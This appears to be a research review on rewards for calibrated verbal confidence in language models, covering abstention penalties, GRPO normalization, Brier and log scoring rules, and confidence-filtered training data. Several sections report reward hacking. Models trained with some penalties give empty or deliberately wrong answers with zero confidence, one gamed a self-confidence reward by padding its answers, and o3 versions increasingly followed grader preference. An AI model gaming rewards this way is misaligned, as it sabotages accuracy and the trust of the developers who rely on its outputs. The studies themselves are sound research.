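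A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*λ*. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*). The grader can make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t* by setting *λ* to *t*/(1 − *t*).

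| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

Anthropic's factual test and TruthRL both use a penalty of 1. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to grade commercial systems that look up documents before they answer. It does not tell the systems about the penalty, so it measures how readily they abstain by default.

Rewarding a model only for right answers can also affect the confidence it states, even though the reward neither encourages nor corrects high stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and nearly all its stated confidence levels were between 0.9 and 1.0. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37,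 but only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### An accuracy target in the prompt

A developer could state the threshold *t* in each prompt and train the model with the matching penalty. In an earlier attempt, the model behaved the same whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of replies to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

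Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and the other half abstain. Their rewards are −1 and 0 with a target of 50%, and −9 and 0 with a target of 90%. After the division, wrong answers score −1 and abstentions score +1 in both cases, so the update no longer reflects the ninefold difference in the penalty. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of that difference, and such groups were rare.

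The researchers removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training, because the large penalties would otherwise dominate the updates. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 49% of questions, up from 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. An operator who asked for 90% accuracy would still have got only 81%.

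### Reward models and confident wording

For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then use its score as the reward. According to *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), Jixuan Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that such reward models tend to give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. Training with such a reward model would raise stated confidence whether or not the answers improved.

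Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, designed to reward high confidence only when the answer is right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both on trivia questions, and neither helped much. Expected calibration error was 0.33 with one and 0.36 with the other, compared with 0.35 for the original model. That test compared the corrections with Bani-Harouni and colleagues' own method on one dataset, so the corrections may do better elsewhere.

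The source of the bias is less clear. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the bias to human annotators, who often prefer confident, fluent answers, but it cites earlier work for this claim and does not test it. Other evidence is mixed. Buyers in Moore's experiments preferred confident advisers, but in the study of hedged answers, human judges did not score hedged answers lower, while a small Llama judge did. Some of the bias may therefore come from AI judges that developers use in place of people.

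### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can also include the confidence report in the reward. In RLCR, the method that Damani and colleagues introduced, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model does best to report its true chance *p* for whatever answer it gives. But the model also chooses the answer, so the reward must not favour an unlikely one. With an honest report, the expected reward is

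*p*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *p*)*p*²

= *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)

= *p*².

This rises with *p*, so a likelier answer always pays more.

This does not hold for every proper scoring rule. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model that reports confidence *c* loses −ln *c* if it is right and −ln(1 − *c*) if it is wrong. If a right answer also earns 1 point, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right earns *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) on average.

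| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

An answer that is certain to be wrong is perfectly calibrated if the model states zero confidence in it, so it incurs no penalty and scores 0. Under the log penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, scores −0.19 on average. Unless the model has an answer with at least a 65% chance of being right, it scores better by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same problem when the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

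Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem and connect them to the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*). Suppose a stated confidence of *c* counts as agreeing to answer at every threshold below *c*, and the reward is a weighted total over those thresholds. They prove that, with any non-negative weights, giving an answer that is less likely to be correct never increases the expected reward. With a weight of 2(1 − *t*) on each threshold, a right answer gets 2*c* − *c*² and a wrong one gets −*c*², which is the RLCR reward.

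### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

Damani and colleagues tested a reward that contained only the Brier penalty, with nothing for correct answers. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

The effect of combining a correctness reward with a log penalty depended on the task. In one test, the model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next. It learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while a model trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time. The prompt had explicitly allowed the invalid answer, which made this strategy easy to find. On HotpotQA, the log penalty did not lead the model to this strategy, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

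Tan and colleagues found the problem on ordinary datasets too. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of math problems and on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random.

| Accuracy (%) | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 39.4 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 31.2 | 38.0 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
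| Minus twice the Brier penalty | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Minus log penalty | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |

On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because a deliberately wrong answer benefits the model most when it is unlikely to answer correctly. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same rewards did little harm on BigMath, and the researchers do not know why. A developer who tested only on BigMath could have wrongly concluded that the rewards were safe.

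A reward can also reduce accuracy even if it never rewards a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues say their safe rewards gave about the same accuracy as the correctness-only reward, but their table shows an exception. On medium DeepMath problems, a hybrid of the Brier and log penalties reached only 22.6%, compared with 39.4%. Under this hybrid, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.15 on average instead of RLCR's 0.25, so the incentive to attempt hard problems may have been too weak.

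### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

*Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem by training only the model's stated confidence. The model answers first, and a logarithmic reward then scores the confidence it reports for that fixed answer. Accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 63%.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains stated confidence without reinforcement learning. It averages the Brier penalty over every confidence the model could state, from 0 to 100, weighting each by the model's probability of stating it. If the model has given a wrong answer and would state 90 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² ≈ 0.58. Training reduces this penalty by making the model more likely to state the lower number.

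| ECE | Training dataset, before | After | Other datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| *Rewarding Doubt*, Llama-3-8B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| *ConfTuner*, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| *ConfTuner*, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

(For RLCR, "before" refers to the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. The methods used different datasets, so the table does not rank them.)

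In three of the four rows, training removed over 90% of the calibration error on the training dataset but only about half on other datasets. Despite these averages, training sometimes failed to improve calibration. *Rewarding Doubt* cut ECE on medical questions from 0.45 to 0.11 but left it at about 0.29 on common-sense questions. AUROC on the common-sense questions still rose from 0.54 to 0.64, which may be the more useful gain for a weighting scheme because recalibration cannot repair a poor ranking.

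RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Adding an analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Confidence values the model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model writes. In a paper on verbalized confidence, Wang and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. They also proved that the size of the training update for any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states that value. A model that almost never states 0.3 therefore learns very slowly to state it, even when doing so would earn a better reward.

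After RLCR training, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters still stated mostly high confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers conclude that training only moved probability between a few favoured numbers and did not teach the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their benchmark results do not support such a strong claim, since average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 for the original model to 0.82 after RLCR.

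Their remedy is to first train the model on examples that cover the whole confidence scale. The target confidence for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that answer, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solved a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning from the right answers only. With this extra stage, ECE after RLCR fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects.

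### What trained confidence measures

Lower calibration error does not show that a model has learned to detect its own mistakes. Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The correlation between prediction and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. This increase overstates the effect of training, because the 0.04 comes from numbers the models wrote and the 0.73 from a probe of their activations.

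On data unlike the training data, the trained confidence tracked how consistent a model's answers were instead of how accurate they were. The two can differ greatly. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three options, including the correct one, 0.01 each, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1.

One Qwen model was trained on medical questions and tested on medical topics it had not seen. Its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for familiar kinds of question.

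This reliance on consistency may partly explain why calibration training works less well on unfamiliar datasets, though Yax and colleagues used a different training method from RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* and *ConfTuner*.

### When confidence is the reward

Some rewards that seem sensible encourage a model to state extreme confidence. If the reward is the stated confidence *c*, the best report is always 1.00. If the reward is *c* for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is *pc*, where *p* is the model's chance of being right, and the best report is still 1.00 even when *p* is only 0.10. Subtracting *c* for a wrong answer makes the average *c*(2*p* − 1), so the best report is 1.00 when *p* is above 0.50 and 0 when it is below. Rewarding confident right answers and punishing confident wrong ones is therefore not enough to make honest reporting the best strategy.

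Experiments that reward a model for confidence have used token probabilities to measure it. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model only for how strongly its token probabilities favoured particular tokens, without checking its answers. The model improved at mathematics about as much as it did when rewarded for correct answers. But when a fixed copy of the model calculated the reward, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding to its answer a problem it had already solved. Confidence can thus be a useful reward where a model's most confident answers are usually right, but training can also raise the score without improving the answers.

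A model might also learn to do what its grader prefers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions more often did what the grader preferred. Such a model might overstate its confidence if its grader preferred high confidence, but this is an inference from a study of a different behaviour.

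### Keeping confident outputs for later training

Developers often train a model on selected outputs from an earlier version. Selecting outputs with high stated confidence could inflate the new model's stated confidence, even if no reward depended on confidence.

Suppose a model answers 60% of a certain kind of question correctly and states a confidence of 0.70 or 0.90 at random, with equal probability. If a filter keeps only the answers stated at 0.90, 60% of them will still be correct. A model that learns to imitate those answers will always state 0.90, so its average overconfidence will rise from 0.20 to 0.30.

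The filter helps somewhat if the model tends to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. If the model states 0.90 for 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 78% of the answers that pass will be right. Training on them may then make the model more accurate. But every training example still has a stated confidence of 0.90, and a model can probably learn to repeat that number more easily than it can learn the missing facts.

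Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Wang and colleagues' first training stage used imitation and cut ECE on mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14 before any reinforcement learning, which shows that imitation can greatly change the confidence a model states. Their proof also suggests that inflation would be hard to reverse with rewards once a model had almost stopped stating low values. But none of these experiments filtered outputs by stated confidence and then retrained a model on them, so the inflation is still a prediction.

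A developer can reduce the risk by deleting the confidence statements from the selected outputs or replacing them with measured success rates, as Wang and colleagues do in part. If the developer knows the right answers, they can select outputs by correctness instead.
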